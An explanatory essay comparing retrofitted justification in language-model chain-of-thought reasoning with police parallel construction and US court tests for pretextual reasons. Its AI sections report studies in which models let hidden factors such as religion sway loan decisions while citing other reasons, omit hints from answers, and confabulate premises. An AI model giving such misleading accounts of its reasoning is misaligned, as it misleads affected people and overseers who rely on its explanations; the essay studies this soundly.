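# Reasons assembled after the answer: retrofitted justification in AI reasoning, compared with parallel construction and the discovery-justification debate

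## What it means to justify an answer after reaching it

Someone retrofits a justification when they reach a conclusion one way, then build a separate case for it and present that case as how they got there. Police investigators do this when they build a second, presentable trail of evidence to hide how they first learned something, a practice called parallel construction. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may do something similar. Many of them write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and readers easily take it for a record of how the model reached the answer. Researchers do too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) examined 1,000 recent papers on such reasoning and found that about a quarter explicitly treated it as a technique for interpreting the model.

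### A loan refusal

In an invented case, a bank uses an AI assistant to screen loan applications. One applicant lives in a district where many earlier borrowers defaulted, and the assistant decides to refuse the loan because of the address. It then writes three reasons that don't mention the address: debt payments already take 41 per cent of the applicant's income, savings would cover less than two months of repayments, and the credit history goes back only three years. All three are true, and a human loan officer might have refused the loan for any of them.

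The first question is whether the refusal or the reasons came first. Here the refusal did. The second is whether the reasons affected the decision. One test is to change the applicant's address, leave the finances alone, and see whether the assistant now approves. Another is to keep the address and cut the debt payments to 15 per cent. If the assistant still refuses and gives a different objection, the debt figure was probably not the basis for the decision. The third question is whether the reasons are good ones. That is a question about lending, so a credit analyst could answer it without knowing anything about the assistant.

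Whether reasons came before an answer, whether they led to it, and whether they are good are separate questions. An assistant might work out the debt load first and refuse because of it, yet be quite wrong about what that debt load implies. In the case described here, the assistant's reasons were respectable, but it found them after deciding to refuse and they played no part in the decision. A reviewer who checks the three figures and finds them correct learns that the refusal is defensible, but not whether the address influenced it.

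Something close to this happens with real models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for factors that affect a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. For each candidate factor, the software writes two versions of every application, one playing the factor up and the other playing it down, and compares the decisions. The researchers counted a factor as hidden if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant margin and the model cited it as a justification in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The debt-to-income ratio was the same in both, but the model called it an insurmountable concern in the refusal and said in the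 approval that creditworthiness outweighed it.

The average effects were small. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 applications, and it cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. For the seven models studied, the hidden factors on the loan task moved approval rates by between 1.5 and 6 points; five models favoured women, and two favoured applications in a formal tone. Some of these shifts may not be caused by the named factor, since rewriting an application can change more than intended. A quality check for that problem removed 42 per cent of the candidate factors.

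The religion example shows that the added sentence changed the decision and that the reasoning left it out. It does not show when the model settled on the refusal, or that the debt ratio had no effect. The sentence about religion may have changed how the model weighed the ratio, and that weighing may then have decided the case. Telling these possibilities apart requires some idea of what happens inside a model while it writes.

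### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next in a text. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model runs once for each token in a reply.

In each run, the text passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token position. Anything the model has worked out but not yet written has to be in these activations. Users never see them, but researchers with access to the model can record them, or alter them and see what happens to the output.

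A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Each run of the model takes every token already written as input, so the model can use this text as scratch paper and reach results that it could not reach in a single run. How much the text helps depends on the task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compares five small models with and without it. On logical deduction, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 65.4 per cent without a chain of thought and 89.6 per cent with one. On spotting anachronisms in statements about history, its score rose only from 87.4 to 87.8 per cent. The model evidently had little need of the text in the second task, but it still wrote text that read like reasoning.

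Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which stated reasoning matches the process that produced the answer. Reasoning that appears above an answer may not have come first in that process, because the order of tokens shows only the order in which the model emitted them. In the best-known demonstration, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, its activations already represented candidate rhymes such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed one candidate at that point and substituted another, the line ended differently. The model had planned the final word before starting the line, and it wrote the earlier words to lead to it.

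Researchers disagree about how common this is. *What's the plan?* (2026) connects it to reasoning by arguing that if a model rationalises an answer suggested in the prompt, that answer must already be influencing the model before the rationalisation begins. It also reports that, across many models, altering activations at the end of one line changed both the coming rhyme and the words leading up to it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three families of models, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, causally relied on that information. Their result means that finding an answer in the activations early does not show that the model used it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* concludes that even large models seldom plan far ahead. The argument here relies only on the weaker point that the layout of a response is no evidence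 of when the model fixed its answer.

Users of the leading commercial models cannot read the raw chain of thought. Anthropic never returns it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, a different model writes a summary, and on the newer Claude models even the summary stays hidden unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds its models' raw reasoning and offers a summary to developers who opt in, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement. Users therefore read an answer, with whatever explanation it contains, and perhaps a summary of a chain of thought that may not have been faithful to begin with.

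A model's chain of thought and its visible answer can differ in the reasons they give. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports on hint tests, in which researchers add a pointer to one answer and check whether the model follows the pointer and says so. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its visible answers. Across all the models, a keyword count found mentions in roughly 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought and 28.6 per cent of the answers. A keyword count is crude, since a model can mention a hint without crediting it, but the gap is large enough that "the model's stated reasons" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies the chain of thought or the answer.

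### Three elements

A justification is retrofitted when its reasons came after the conclusion, had no effect on it, and are presented as the way it was reached.

*Later* means after the conclusion was settled, and a conclusion may be settled well before it is written down. Researchers call reasoning text post-hoc when a model writes it with the answer already settled, and Cox and colleagues call such an answer pre-committed. Post-hoc reasoning is a broader category than retrofitted justification, which requires two other features besides lateness.

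Reasons are *inert* when they neither helped to produce the conclusion nor help to sustain it. The definition covers sustaining because people and models can come to a view for one reason and keep it for another. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the basing relation, and they distinguish those reasons from ones the person merely has.

For a justification to be retrofitted, the considerations it cites must have played no part in reaching the answer. It is not enough that the sentences stating them had no effect. Suppose the loan assistant had registered the 41 per cent debt load while reading the file, decided to refuse because of it, and only then written a sentence about debt. That sentence would have had no effect on the decision, but it would still be a true account of it, just as a chess player can see a move at a glance and afterwards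 explain correctly why it was good. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) observed something similar in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. They gave models questions with a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and tracked the probability of the final answer as the reasoning went on. On difficult science questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B sometimes openly credited the cue while its confidence in the cued answer stayed high and roughly level throughout. In these cases the written reasoning came after the model had largely settled on its answer and had little influence on it, but what it said about the cue was true.

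Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found the reverse in some smaller models, where reasoning that never mentioned the cue pushed the model step by step towards the cued answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) likewise suggests that whether reasoning comes after the answer may not be directly related to whether it is unfaithful. Models tended to give the same answer with and without reasoning when their initial belief was strong, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when that belief was weak.

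Reasons can be *presented as the route* to an answer without any intention to deceive. A text that begins with a promise to think the problem through and ends with a conclusion presents itself as the route to that conclusion, whatever produced it. A letter saying that a bank refused a loan "because" of the applicant's debts likewise presents those debts as the route to the refusal.

### Four cases

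Three versions of the loan refusal and one example from mathematics show what the definition lets in.

| Case | Later than the conclusion? | Inert? | Presented as the route? | Retrofitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant works out the debt load and refuses because of it | No | No | Yes | No |
| The assistant leans towards refusal, then checks figures that could have changed the outcome | Later than the first guess | No | Yes | No |
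| The assistant refuses because of the address and cites the finances | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A mathematician guesses a theorem and later publishes a proof | Later than the guess | Usually not | No | No |

Justification is harder to judge when a guess came before the reasons than when the reasons led to the answer. A doctor often has a diagnosis in mind within a minute and then orders tests. Nobody would call the test results a pretext if a different result would have changed the diagnosis, because the doctor then keeps the diagnosis on the basis of the tests.

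Recognising this situation in models takes more than one experiment. Cox and colleagues took cases where models had answered correctly and altered the reasoning in two ways. When they deleted it, the answer changed at most a fifth of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, which suggests that the answer was mostly fixed beforehand. When they replaced it with reasoning that pointed to a wrong answer, the models often switched, and on the anachronism task every model did so more than half the time. An answer can therefore form early and still change in response to later reasoning.

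A model that would yield to contrary reasoning planted by someone else might still never write any itself, in which case it would not revise its answers on its own. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that, on commonsense and analytical questions, ordinary chat models ended with a different answer from their initial one in 25 per cent of cases, and models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length did so in 24 per cent. For distilled models, which learn from the written reasoning of a stronger model, the figure was 65 per cent. So models' own reasoning does sometimes overturn a first answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also point out that a model that keeps its first answer may have considered alternatives before returning to it, so an unchanged answer does not by itself show that the reasoning was post-hoc.

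Of the four cases, only the refusal over the address qualifies, because it has all three features. The published proof lacks the third. Mathematicians do not present a proof as a record of how they found the theorem, and readers do not take it for one, so nobody is misled when it is written months after the guess. The proof is also rarely inert, since a mathematician is usually not entitled to assert the guess without it.

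### Error, invention and omission

Several other faults of reasoning look similar on the page. Plain error is the easiest to distinguish from retrofitted justification. A model that adds up the debts wrongly and refuses the loan because of the wrong total has given its actual reason, though that reason is mistaken. Retrofitted reasons can be entirely correct, as they are in the invented case.

A model's justification may also rest on invented facts. Cox and colleagues steered models towards wrong answers by altering their activations, then sorted the resulting reasoning by whether its premises were true and whether the conclusion followed. In one instance, a model that had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi accepted it after steering, and supported the change by stating that Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, though some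 psychologists and philosophers also use that word for unknowingly giving reasons that were not one's real ones. The false premise strongly suggests that the model built the reasoning to fit the answer. But a model can also invent a fact first and reach a wrong conclusion because of it. A check for false premises would also fail to flag the loan assistant, which invented nothing.

Omission causes the most trouble because many experiments on faithfulness measure it, by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this treats an incomplete account as an unfaithful one. A few paragraphs cannot list everything that affected a computation over billions of numbers, but what they do include may be accurate. Zaman and Srivastava tested this by taking reasoning that models had written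 under the influence of a hint without mentioning it, and attaching it to the original question with the hint removed. The hinted answer still became more probable, so the text itself was carrying the hint's effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a similar possibility, in which a subtle bias builds up as the reasoning proceeds, mostly without being mentioned.

The hint also affected the answer directly, bypassing the reasoning, and for some models and tasks this direct effect was larger than the effect through the reasoning. Inertness is therefore a matter of degree. If the loan assistant refused partly because of its assessment of the debt ratio and partly as a direct result of the address, the debt ratio contributed to the decision, and the refusal letter was incomplete but not retrofitted in the strict sense. The applicant would still have good reason to feel misled by it.

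## Parallel construction: hiding how an investigation began

Perhaps nobody can say for certain why the loan assistant refused. But when police disguise how a case began, someone knows the true origin, and it has sometimes come out in court. In those cases, the official account can be compared with the real one. *Dark Side* (2018), an investigation by the international campaign group Human Rights Watch, examines such cases in the United States and counts only deliberate concealment as parallel construction.

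### A traffic stop, step by step

Suppose federal agents learn, from a source they want to keep secret, that a blue van with Florida plates will carry heroin north at the weekend. Nathaniel Burney, a former narcotics prosecutor in Manhattan, gives this example in a blog post that Human Rights Watch quotes. The agents cannot use the tip in court without exposing the source, so they need another way to reach the heroin.

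They contact the state or local police, describe the van and ask for a stop. Sometimes they don't mention the investigation behind the request. The local officer has to find an independent ground for stopping the van. Some written alerts include instructions for officers to develop their "own probable cause", the factual basis that US law requires.

The officer follows the van and waits for a traffic violation, such as speeding, changing lanes without a signal, or having windows that are too dark. Burney thinks it is practically impossible to drive very far without committing some violation. In *Whren v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that an officer with probable cause to believe a driver has broken a traffic law may stop the car regardless of any other motive.

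The officer then asks the driver for consent to search the van. If the driver refuses, a colleague may bring a dog to sniff the van for drugs, which needs no warrant. The dog reacts, and the officers search the van and find the heroin. Their report starts with the lane change. A former federal agent told Reuters reporters Shiffman and Cooke that after such arrests, agents pretended the investigation had begun with the traffic stop.

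Every sentence in the report may be true, but where it begins misleads readers into assuming that a patrol officer found the heroin by luck. Under cross-examination, a Georgia state trooper insisted that there had been a valid reason for the stop, but agreed that it also involved pretending, so that the driver would not realise an informant was involved.

Police call this a wall stop or a whisper stop. A detective in a Utah case explained in 2005 that officers were trying to build a wall between their investigation and the suspect. In a whisper stop, as a federal appeals court described it, the government tells local police that a vehicle contains drugs but asks them to find their own grounds for stopping it.

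Some versions are more deceptive. In one case, officers told a driver they had seen a traffic violation when none had occurred. The appeals court upheld the stop, although Judge Marsha Berzon wrote that the precedents behind the ruling enabled "artifice and abuse". In another case, the government staged a traffic accident and the theft of the suspect's car to hide its surveillance.

Besides using traffic stops, agents can issue an ordinary subpoena for phone records they have already seen through a secret programme. Defence lawyers in New Mexico alleged that an agent secretly searched luggage on a long-distance bus during a layover, waited for the passengers to return, and then asked the owner of one bag for consent to search it.

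### The Special Operations Division and the Reuters reports

Most of the evidence concerns the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that enforces US drug laws, particularly its Special Operations Division. The DEA set up the division in 1994 to share intelligence among police and intelligence agencies. Reuters counted two dozen partner agencies, including the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which carries out electronic surveillance. The division passes tips to investigators around the country on the understanding that they will not be revealed in court. It usually does not say where a tip came from, even to the officers and prosecutors who use it. Arthur Rizer, a federal prosecutor who worked there from 2010 to 2013, told Human Rights Watch that the aim was to give officers just enough information to start an investigation.

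The idea is older than the division. In 1976, a committee of US intelligence officials was looking for ways to keep surveillance methods from being revealed in drug trials. A government document from 1983 proposed helping drug agencies develop evidence independently, so as to "build a firebreak" in the trail leading back to intelligence sources. Human Rights Watch found published court opinions on stops that may have been of this kind, the earliest concerning Indiana and Illinois in 1985.

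The practice became widely known in August 2013, when Shiffman and Cooke reported on documents used to train federal agents to "recreate" the investigative trail. Shiffman told Democracy Now!, a US news programme, that they had also spoken to one or two dozen agents. Two days after the first story, Reuters reported that the US tax agency's manual had once carried similar instructions. EFF (2013), a digital-rights group, reproduces the passage, which directed tax agents to leave the division's tips out of affidavits, court proceedings and investigative files. The entry went online in 2005, and the agency removed it in early 2007.

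For *DEA policies on "parallel construction"*, the journalist Ciaramella then requested the DEA's policies and training materials under freedom-of-information law. The documents he obtained include training notes with two instructions that are hard to reconcile. Agents must keep investigations transparent, because they have to prove their case to a jury, but they must also protect the sources and methods behind some of their information.

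### How common is it?

Human Rights Watch studied parallel construction from April 2016 to October 2017. Its researchers read court records from 95 federal and state criminal cases and several hundred pages of government documents. They held 24 interviews with defence lawyers, current and former officials, and experts from civil-society groups. The Justice Department and the DEA declined to comment.

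The 95 cases include both confirmed and suspected instances. In some, the government admitted to a wall stop. In others, a defence lawyer suspected a hidden source but never found out whether there was one. One lawyer in Texas, whose client was charged with selling synthetic marijuana from a smoke shop, pointed out that the government had handed over a large amount of evidence but nothing that showed how the investigation began. The FBI had originally included the client in a terrorism investigation, so the lawyer suspected secret surveillance. Prosecutors called the lawyer's request a "speculative fishing expedition" and neither confirmed nor denied the surveillance. They also objected that the defendant had no evidence of surveillance, although secrecy makes such evidence hard to obtain.

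The researchers' search method also limited what they could learn. They searched a legal database for terms such as "wall stop" and "whisper stop" and found dozens of published opinions. Such a search can find only cases in which the investigation's origin came out and a judge wrote about it. Many US defendants plead guilty before a court has written anything, and successful concealment leaves no phrase to search for. Human Rights Watch's *What does parallel construction look like?* (2018), an interview about the investigation, compares the problem to spotting something hidden beneath a newly laid floor.

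Insiders gave different estimates of how common parallel construction was. A senior DEA official told Reuters that agents used it every day, and Rizer called the use of the division's tips in prosecutions "a daily affair". Robert Litt, a former general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, was confident that it was used in only a small minority of criminal cases. All three could be right, since US courts handle so many criminal cases that a daily practice might still affect only a small share of them. They may also have been counting different things, since Rizer was talking about the use of tips, which would include any that prosecutors later disclosed.

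The documents and court records establish that the practice exists, that the DEA trained its agents in it, and that other agencies, including the FBI and the immigration service, have asked for wall stops. They don't show how often the practice is used, how often the hidden first step was illegal, or how often the concealment lasted to the end of a case. The DEA may be prominent in these records partly because that is where reporters and lawyers have looked.

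### The officials' defence

Officials say they keep the process secret to protect sources and methods. An informant whose role becomes public may be in danger, and traffickers who learn how agents track their phones can change their habits. Two senior DEA officials told Reuters that the practice was perfectly legal, that it dated from the late 1990s, and that every attorney general since then had reviewed it (Taipei Times, 2013). A former federal prosecutor told Human Rights Watch that pretextual stops bothered him a little but were acceptable if they kept 100 kilograms of drugs off the street.

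Officials can also point out that nobody planted the heroin and that the officers had legal grounds for the stop and the search. Courts sometimes admit evidence from a genuinely independent source even when an earlier search was illegal, and the government appears to rely on this rule. Litt argued that a defendant has no general right to challenge government activity that did not lead to the evidence in the case.

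A review by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, partly supports this position. *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019) covers three programmes through which the DEA collected or searched records in bulk. For two of them, agents had instructions to keep the results out of court papers and to "parallel construct" the information before using it. The Inspector General found nothing inherently inappropriate in obtaining the same evidence again by other legal means, and compared this to checking a confidential tip by conventional police work.

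In March 2025 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General issued a revised version that restored many details about one of these programmes, Hemisphere, in which a telephone company searches its own store of billions of call records and sends leads to investigators. The results were not always precise, and one DEA analyst put their accuracy in picking out relevant numbers at about 80 per cent, a figure the Inspector General could not confirm. They were also not a complete record of a suspect's calls, so agents had a practical reason to send an ordinary subpoena to the suspect's own phone company. In such a case the subpoenaed records are better evidence than the Hemisphere results, and they give agents a chance to catch a false lead.

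### The first step goes untested

The main objection is that neither the defendant nor the judge can test a step they do not know about. If the first step was illegal, a court might exclude all the evidence that followed from it. A judge should then decide whether the second route was really independent, but under parallel construction the government decides this privately and in its own favour.

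Judge Elizabeth Laporte and a prosecutor, Waqar Hasib, disagreed about parallel construction at a hearing in California in December 2013. Laporte said she would be concerned if officers carried out a legal search only because of what they had learned from an earlier illegal one. Hasib agreed that it would be a problem to give a judge an affidavit that misstated its source, but he had no concern about agents who used one technique and then recreated the result with another. Laporte let the government withhold the subpoenas at issue because nothing showed that it had hidden anything in that case, though she said she wondered whether it had.

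*Arizona v. Wakil* shows that disclosing why police really stopped a car can change the outcome of a case. The government had put a tracking device on the defendant's rental car without a warrant. Police then stopped the car, citing an improper attachment on the windshield, and a state court convicted him. Proceedings in a federal court later revealed that the stop was a pretext. The facts about the windshield were the same as before, but the state judge now knew about the illegal tracking. The judge overturned the conviction because of it and rejected the argument that the attachment had supplied an independent basis for the stop.

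Concealment can also hide facts that bear on guilt. Defendants who do not know how a case began cannot ask about problems such as entrapment, mistakes or biased witnesses, according to a passage from the Reuters story quoted in emptywheel's *About the Reuters DEA Special Operations Division Story*. This matters more when a case depends on identifying a suspect than when police find physical evidence, such as heroin in a van. Human Rights Watch gives a hypothetical example in which police identify a robbery suspect with faulty facial recognition software, send an informant to talk to him, and then present that conversation as the start of the case.

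The need to protect sources does not fully answer these objections, because investigators can keep a secret from traffickers without keeping it from the court. The Inspector General's review points out that prosecutors can ask for a protective order, put sensitive material before a judge in sealed proceedings, or drop charges. But prosecutors can use those options only if they know there is something to protect, and DEA training materials said that results from one of the programmes could not be shared with them. The Inspector General found this troubling, since prosecutors must search investigators' files for material that the defence may be entitled to see. The DEA denied using parallel construction to keep prosecutors from meeting that duty. Checking the denial was outside the review's scope, so it clears the second route but does not establish whether agents hid the first from people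 who needed to know about it.

The review recommended a full examination of the DEA's policies on parallel construction, and clearer guidance that the practice does not replace the duty to disclose. The Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General said that the Department and the DEA accepted all 16 of its recommendations. None of them appears in *Recommendations Issued by the Office of the Inspector General* (2024), which lists those still open at the end of May 2024, and the Department's *Annual Report to Congress on Outstanding GAO and OIG Recommendations* (2026) does not list them as unfinished. The Inspector General closes a recommendation only after full implementation, so the examination presumably took place, but neither document gives its results.

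### Sound evidence, false origin

The evidence in such a case may be sound even though the account of how the police found it is false. A laboratory test can show that the powder is heroin, and the dog's handler can testify that the dog reacted, but neither explains why the officers picked that van.

Unlike the loan assistant's three figures, the search of the van affects the outcome. If the tip had been wrong, the officers would have found nothing and there would be no prosecution. The lane change is closer to an inert reason, because it determined when the officers pulled the van over, but they had already chosen the van. In parallel construction, therefore, the police's explanation for the stop fits the definition of retrofitted justification, but their evidence that the van carried heroin does not.

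The practice has five elements, and removing any one of them leaves something different.

| Element | In the traffic stop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A first route | A secret tip identifies the van | A patrol officer finds the heroin by chance |
| A second route that could stand alone | The lane change, the dog and the search would justify an arrest without the tip | The officers invent the lane change, and the report is simply false |
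| Knowledge of both | Federal agents have the tip and ask for the stop | Two police forces reach the same van separately |
| Concealment | The report begins with the stop | Police openly confirm a tip |
| A duty to disclose | Prosecutors must give the defence evidence that favours the accused | A mathematician publishes a proof and leaves out the guess that led to it |

Some of the people involved may not know how the investigation began. A local officer who receives only a description of the van can write an honest report of everything he or she saw, while the federal agents who asked for the stop know that the report leaves out the beginning. The scope of the duty to disclose is also disputed. Prosecutors have argued in several cases that the NSA is not part of the "prosecution team", and that they therefore have no obligation to find out what it contributed.

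These two elements are also the hardest to carry over to a language model. A judge can order a prosecutor to ask the agencies how a case began, but researchers need experiments to find out whether a model that worked backwards from an answer internally represents both the route it took and the one it presents.

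## How courts detect reasons supplied later

Judges often have to decide whether the reason someone gives for a decision is the one they acted on. If it isn't, lawyers call it a pretext. People rarely admit to a pretext, so US courts look for other evidence, such as the order of events or how the same person treated similar cases. In some settings, the courts have decided not to look for pretexts.

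### Two entries into one warehouse

On the afternoon of 6 April 1983, federal agents in South Boston watched two drug suspects, Michael Murray and James Carter, drive a truck and a camper into a warehouse and leave about 20 minutes later. Other drivers took over the vehicles, and agents stopped them and found marijuana inside. Several agents then forced their way into the warehouse without a warrant, saw bales wrapped in burlap, and left without touching them. They applied for a warrant but did not mention the entry. About eight hours after the first entry, they returned with the warrant and seized 270 bales of marijuana.

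US courts normally exclude evidence that results from an unlawful search, but since 1920 they have made an exception for evidence that police also obtain from an independent source. Exclusion is meant to put the police where they would have been if they had obeyed the law, not in a worse position. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that the exception could cover bales of marijuana that agents had already seen during an unlawful entry.

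Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, made this depend on whether what the agents saw in the warehouse prompted them to seek the warrant, and whether they told the magistrate, the judicial officer who issued it, anything they had learned there that affected the decision. The application did not mention the entry, but the trial court had never found that the agents would have applied for a warrant without going in first. An appeals court was "absolutely certain" that the entry had contributed nothing. Scalia replied that finding such facts was the trial court's job, and the Court sent the case back.

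Scalia asked whether the agents would have sought the warrant if they had never gone in. If so, he held, the evidence was admissible. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, asked what they would have done if they had gone in and found nothing. He doubted that they would then have sworn to a magistrate that the building probably contained drugs and come back to search it again. He thought the entry let the agents check, with little to lose, whether a warrant was worth the trouble, even if they had always meant to get one. Scalia thought this irrelevant because no fruitless search had taken place. Researchers testing a language model face a similar choice between deleting its reasoning and replacing it.

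Marshall objected mainly that officers control the evidence about whether a warrant search was independent of an earlier unlawful entry. They can leave the entry out of the warrant application and testify later that they had always intended to apply. A defendant can do little more than argue that they are not credible. Marshall therefore wanted courts to insist on facts they could check. In this case, the agents had not begun to prepare an application before they entered, and an FBI supervisor said they had not discussed one. The same team carried out both searches.

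Scalia answered that trial judges need not accept officers' assurances, and that the exception does not apply when the facts make those assurances implausible. He also thought that officers with enough evidence for a warrant would be foolish to enter without one and risk having all the evidence in the building suppressed. Scalia's question about the warrant is reasonable, but Marshall was right that a court with only the agents' testimony will struggle to answer it.

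The agents' silence also helped them, since a magistrate cannot be influenced by an entry he or she knows nothing about. The Alameda County District Attorney's Office, however, advises officers in this position to tell the judge about the earlier search, whether it was legal or not, in *Inevitable Discovery Independent Source*.

### A search that would have succeeded

Another exception covers evidence that police obtained unlawfully but would eventually have found lawfully. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Nix v. Williams* (1984), Iowa police were driving Robert Williams, a suspect in the disappearance of a ten-year-old girl, back to Des Moines. They had told his lawyer they would not question him, but one officer started a conversation, and Williams directed them to the girl's body. A search with 200 volunteers was already under way and stopped once Williams had led police there.

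The Court allowed evidence about the body because the searchers were approaching it and would have found it. Prosecutors must show that such a discovery was more likely than not, but they need not show that the officers acted in good faith. *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule* explains that police who rely on an independent source must actually have obtained the evidence legally, whereas inevitable discovery requires only that they would have.

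Claims about what would have happened are easy to make afterwards. The claim in Williams's case was convincing because the search had started before he spoke, and other people could confirm how far it had got. The bank in the loan example might also argue that it would have refused the applicant anyway because of their debts. That argument would be strong if the bank already had a written rule against lending to anyone whose debt payments exceeded 40 per cent of income, and had applied it to everybody, but weak if the only evidence was that the refusal letter mentioned debt. Even the strong argument would show only that the applicant was going to be refused, not whether the address was the reason this time.

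### Holding an agency to the reasons it gave

Courts are stricter about late reasons when they review a government agency. The leading case began when managers of the Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, was considering plans to reorganise the company. If the managers had been able to convert their shares like other investors, they would have held more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud, but it approved the reorganisation only on terms that made the managers surrender the shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest. It reasoned that existing court decisions about trustees ruled out such purchases.

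In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), Justice Felix Frankfurter concluded that the earlier court decisions the SEC had relied on did not support its order. The SEC also defended the order before the Court on different grounds, arguing that managers have a great deal of control over the timing and course of a reorganisation, and that its own experience qualified it to judge the dangers. Frankfurter accepted that the SEC had the power to act on such grounds, but it had not done so when it issued the order, so the Court would not use them to uphold it.

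Appeal courts treat lower courts differently, upholding a correct judgment even if the judge gave the wrong reason for it. This also protects a judge who reached the judgment by a hunch. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds federal laws on grounds that Congress did not state. Frankfurter explained the difference by who has the power to decide. An appeal court can settle a legal question itself, so sending the case back would waste time. But Congress had given the SEC the job of judging what was fair to investors, and a court that upheld the SEC's order on a new ground would be making that judgment for the SEC.

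A judge can apply this rule by comparing the reason offered in court with the one in the agency's decision, without evidence about anybody's state of mind. The drawback became clear when the case went back to the SEC, which reached the same result with a fuller justification based on its experience and the statute. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. The majority said that the SEC had been bound to consider the problem afresh, and that its earlier legal mistake gave the managers no right to a profit.

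Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, pointed out that the order, the evidence and the relevant legislation had not changed, and wrote that the ruling reduced judicial review to "a mere feint". He also mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem that the majority itself said the SEC had never faced. Justice Hugo Black had complained in 1943 that the Court was merely requiring the SEC to "use more words".

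Jackson's complaint has merit if the rule is meant to find out why an agency acted, because an explanation written by officials who have already announced the result is weak evidence of their reasons. But the rule also makes the agency adopt its new reasons officially, so judges can examine them and hold the agency to them. How often an agency must do this is still disputed. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), a case about flavoured e-cigarettes, the Supreme Court told a lower court to reconsider whether the FDA's mistake had been harmless.

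### The census question

An agency can also give a false reason from the start. In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in voting. Ross gave this reason when he announced the decision, so nobody could object that he had thought of it afterward.

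Evidence that came out in the lawsuit did not match Ross's explanation. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Department of Commerce v. New York*, a law firm's summary, quotes the Court's account, in which Ross was determined to bring back the question from the time he took office and told his staff to make it happen. Commerce officials explored whether another agency would ask for the data. Ross then personally asked the Attorney General whether the Justice Department would make the request. He had therefore sought the request that he later presented as the reason for his decision.

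In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed to send the decision to add a citizenship question to the census back to the Commerce Department, because the evidence did not match Secretary Wilbur Ross's explanation. According to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the same judgment found that his decision to ask the question violated neither the Constitution's census clause nor the Census Act. The Court rejected his reason as contrived even though he could lawfully have asked the question.

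The Court did not object to unstated motives in themselves, which officials often have. In a passage quoted in Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees With Judge Furman That Census Citizenship Question Was Added*, it said that an agency typically has unstated reasons as well as stated ones, but that in this case the sole stated reason seemed contrived. The reason Ross gave apparently played no part in his decision.

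Several justices thought the Court should not have questioned whether the stated reason was the real one. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action as pretextual. Independent Women's Forum's *The Supreme Court's Fractured Decision on the Citizenship Question* (2019) endorses his point. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that courts had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were his "only reasons or his real reasons", as WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* reports.

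The ruling also had a limited effect. SCOTUSblog noted that the administration could still try again to add the question, but the administration had told the justices that it needed to finalise the questionnaire by the end of that month. The census went ahead without the question. With more time, Ross might have done what the SEC did and returned with a better reason. Few people who sue an agency learn as much about its internal discussions as these challengers did, and even they never got to question Ross under oath.

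### Strikes against jurors

In US trials, lawyers on each side may use peremptory strikes to remove some prospective jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the prosecutor had used them to remove all four Black people from the panel at a Black man's burglary trial. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not strike jurors because of their race, and that the strikes in a single trial can be suspicious enough to require an explanation.

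The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026) restates the procedure judges must follow. The defence first points to signs of discrimination, such as a high rate of strikes against Black jurors. The prosecutor must then give a race-neutral reason for each strike. Finally, the defence can argue that these reasons are pretexts, and the judge decides whether they were the real ones.

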